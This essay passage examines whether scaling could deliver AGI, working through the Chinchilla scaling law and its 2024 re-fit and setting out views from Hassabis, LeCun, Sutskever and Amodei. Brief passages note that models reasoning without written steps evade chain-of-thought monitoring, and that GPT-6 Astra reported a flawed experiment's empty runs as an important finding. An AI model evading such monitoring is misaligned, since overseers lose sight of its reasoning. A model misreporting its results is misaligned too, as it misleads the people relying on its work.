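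Testing models before release is compatible with maximum scaling, because a laboratory could train as large a model as it liked and then submit it. But according to the essay, the body could also coordinate "a slowdown in development" among the leading laboratories if the situation were serious enough. That would give Hassabis the coordination he asked for at Davos, but the laboratories would no longer be pushing scaling to the maximum.

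## Could scaling be the whole of AGI?

Hassabis's claim that scaling "could be the entirety" of an AGI system is hard to test, partly because people disagree about which improvements count as scaling.

### What a scaling law predicts

DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models. The smallest had 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and the largest over 16 billion. Each read between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. The researchers then fitted a formula to the models' final errors, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

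loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The loss measures the model's error in predicting text. The first term, 1.69, is the error even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the error from the model's finite size, and the third is the error from training it on a finite amount of text.

To test their results, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for a model of that size trained on that much data. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the loss falls to about 1.81, and the avoidable part of it falls from 0.25 to 0.12. This takes about 100 times the computing power, because the computing power needed grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and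 colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

The numbers in the formula are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's charts and refitted the formula. It found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding the published numbers had made the fit worse.

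| | Original formula | 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited parameters and tokens | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Under the re-fitted formula, no model, however large, could reach the loss of 1.81 that the original formula predicts for just a larger Chinchilla. The re-fitted floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the two formulas don't strictly contradict each other, but the discrepancy is a reason not to read much into either one's prediction of where scaling ends.

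The formula's practical advice has held up better than its forecasts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that a laboratory should increase parameters and data in roughly equal proportion. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), researchers fitted the formula to training runs that used little computing power and tested it on runs that used up to 50 times as much. Its predictions got worse as the difference in computing power grew.

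Scaling laws don't predict abilities, but loss and ability are somewhat related. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that OpenAI models with lower perplexity after pre-training were better at reasoning without writing out their steps. Perplexity is loss on another scale. A loss of 1.94 is like choosing between seven equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.81 is like choosing between six. draganover (2026) collects more evidence of the same pattern in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

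This gain came from both scale and new methods, because some changes to the network's design also improved unwritten reasoning. (A model that can reason without writing is harder to monitor, because laboratories look for bad behaviour partly by reading what a model writes while it thinks.) So a lower loss does bring at least one useful ability, but nobody has a similar curve for the ability to invent a theory.

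### What counts as scaling

Most people would call it scaling when a lab learns to use the same computing power better, even without buying more chips. DeepMind did this with Chinchilla, which used the same computing power as its earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Reasoning models are harder to classify, because OpenAI needed a method for training them before it could scale anything. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, traces these models to a research project called RLSlow, which in mid-2023 produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up their training.

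When Kantrowitz asked about Deep Think, Hassabis called it "maybe part of" a breakthrough, but he also counts innovation as part of scaling. So an idea can start out as part of a breakthrough and become part of scaling once every laboratory uses it. If scaling includes all such ideas, it can more easily turn out to be "the entirety" of AGI.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw a more careful distinction. One of them is Shane Legg, who founded the company with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They describe the current recipe as pre-training a large transformer on human data, fine-tuning it in several stages, freezing its parameters, and then letting it think at length and use tools. They write that there is "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe is not enough for human-level AGI. This is their impression of the field, not a poll result, but they have no obvious reason to talk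 down their own company's methods.

They think the missing ingredients include continual learning, almost unlimited context, and better decisions in situations that change as the system acts. But they call these "evolutions" of the current approach, because many researchers are already working on them with the biggest models. They reserve the term "paradigm shift" for a change such as a completely new architecture.

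If scaling means increasing N and D in the 2022 recipe, it almost certainly won't be the whole of AGI, since the leading laboratories have already added reasoning and tool use. If it includes every evolution on Genewein and colleagues' list, it could well be the whole, but then the claim means little more than that AGI will develop from today's models. Hassabis's view is in between, since he counts only routine invention as scaling. For him, the question is whether something like continual learning will come from many small improvements or from one large idea.

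There is some evidence that small improvements add up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. Since the factors multiply, algorithms account for about 45% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the algorithmic gain came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. This shows that steady invention can greatly reduce the computing power needed for existing abilities, but not that it will produce an ability that is missing altogether.

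### The disagreement among researchers

LeCun thinks that language models are the wrong thing to scale. He argues that text contains too little about how the physical world behaves, and that a young child takes in far more information by seeing than a language model gets from reading. He wants systems to learn a world model that they can use to plan and to predict the results of their actions. He also wants this model to predict abstract descriptions of what will happen, without details that nobody could foresee.

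Hassabis agrees with more of this than his dismissal of LeCun suggests. He told Kantrowitz that world models are essential for AGI because a system needs them to plan far ahead in the real world. He had also told him that errors in a world model can compound over a long plan. He differs in thinking that large foundation models can become world models. His evidence is Veo, Google's video generator, which makes liquids and light behave fairly realistically although nobody programmed the physics into it. He admits that it isn't accurate yet. Realistic-looking videos are also weaker evidence than he implies, because a robot needs to predict what will happen if it pushes a glass, and a plausible video of a falling glass doesn't quite show that.

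Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts pure scaling for another reason. In November 2025, about a week before the Axios summit, he told Patel that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers. He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main worry was that models generalize much worse than people do. They can do very well on a hard test and then, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

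The Chinchilla formula can't settle whether he is right. It predicts that a hundredfold increase in training compute would halve the avoidable error in predicting text, but Sutskever could accept that and still expect the larger model to keep bringing back bugs it had already fixed.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the best-known leader on the other side, has long argued that clever methods matter less than a few basic inputs: computing power, plenty of good and varied data, enough training time, and a goal that training can keep improving on. On the Davos panel with Hassabis, he said he expected models that are good at coding and AI research to help build their successors. If that works, any missing idea might come from the models.

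Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* defends forecasts based on scaling, even if scaling alone proves insufficient. It argues that language models still improve with scale, so the laboratories have no need to risk a new approach. If that improvement stops, it predicts, they will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and one will let scaling continue. The trend could then continue to AGI even if the last stretch depends on a new idea.

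The "few months" is the weak point, because it assumes that a good enough proposal already exists. LeCun would say that his is good enough, though others might doubt that any proposal is. But if Hassabis is right that half of his company's effort goes into new ideas, there should at least be plenty to try.

### Gemini 3 and the supply of data

Gemini 3 was good evidence that scaling hadn't stopped working. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead the Gemini project and co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, wrote on X that the team had improved both pre-training and post-training. He said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight", and that post-training still had lots of room for better algorithms. He credited both scale and new methods without saying how much each contributed, and he was announcing his own product.

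The worry that scaling would hit a wall had come largely from the limited supply of data. According to the formula, if Chinchilla's training text stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model could only get the loss down to about 1.85. Making both the model and the data ten times larger would lower it further. Computing power alone can't make up for a lack of text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

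Hassabis told Kantrowitz that there was "some truth" in the worry but DeepMind could still get more out of the data it had. Laboratories can also train on material that models produce. Doing this carelessly can make a model degenerate, so they need a way to tell good material from bad. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so a model can practise on an enormous number of problems and learn only from its successes. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a research plan is wise, which probably helps explain why models have improved so unevenly.

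### The missing abilities in 2026

**Continual learning and memory** show the least clear progress. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that putting a user's data into the context window isn't enough, and that ideally learning would change the model itself. DeepMind's game-playing systems learned from their own experience, but in small, orderly environments, and he didn't know whether the same methods would work in the messy real world. One known difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network had already learned.

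Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models get better at a hard task by attempting it. The results suggested that they struggle to. However, OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Picking up a new game within one session is a real form of learning, but it doesn't show that a model can retain what it learned a month later, which is the ability Hassabis says is missing.

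Some researchers would count saving notes and looking them up later as continual learning, even if the system's parameters don't change. By that standard, today's agents already have a basic version. Better note-keeping is the sort of small improvement that Hassabis counts as scaling, so if it turns out to be enough, he should think it more likely that scaling is "the entirety" of AGI.

**Long-term planning** has improved quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs. A player builds a deck of cards through a long series of fights, and a poor choice early can lose the game much later. The figure is for the easiest difficulty, and it isn't known how much of the gain came from larger models and how much from better training. The game also requires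 planning over a much shorter period than the example Hassabis gave Kantrowitz, of someone who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years.

In May 2025 Hassabis proposed a test for consistency to Kantrowitz. A team of experts should need a couple of months to find an obvious flaw in an AGI, whereas one person could find a flaw in the chatbots of the time within minutes.

Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work suggest that the best ones still fail at some of it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported this as an important finding about those models. An experienced researcher would have spotted the mistake quickly. In general, the models Epoch tested did better at well-defined work, such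 as coding, than at tasks that called for judgement.

A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. That fits Sutskever's complaint that models do better on tests than at work.

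But Fable's score is also evidence that the problem isn't permanent. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 65% in October, so if the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic gained 17 points with one new version. It isn't known whether the gain came from a larger model or better training. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the management professor Ethan Mollick has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". By Hassabis's definition, a jagged system isn't yet general, so the term contradicts itself.

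**Original invention.** On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude (Understanding AI covered it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis is about how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The proof is correct and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

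Ten months earlier, Hassabis had told Kantrowitz that today's systems were "nowhere near" true invention, no matter how many of Paul Erdős's open problems they solved. He wanted a system to propose a breakthrough conjecture, which he considered much harder than proving one. On a strict reading of that demand, the Riemann proof doesn't meet it, because Bernhard Riemann supplied the conjecture and Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end.

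Still, the proof should count for more than just another solved problem. Mathematicians often have to invent new concepts to prove an old conjecture, so proving and inventing aren't as separate as Hassabis makes them sound. He was right that solving many modest problems needn't add up to invention, but this was about the hardest problem anyone could have chosen. The proof should make people less confident that invention needs a separate breakthrough. It isn't known how much of Claude's mathematical ability came from scale and how much from new training methods.

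Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Mowshowitz, but these too were questions physicists had already asked. To come up with a new theory, a system would also have to judge which of its many possible ideas were worth pursuing. Scaling can supply more ideas, but on Epoch's research tasks, Hong found that models tended to reuse existing ideas, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.
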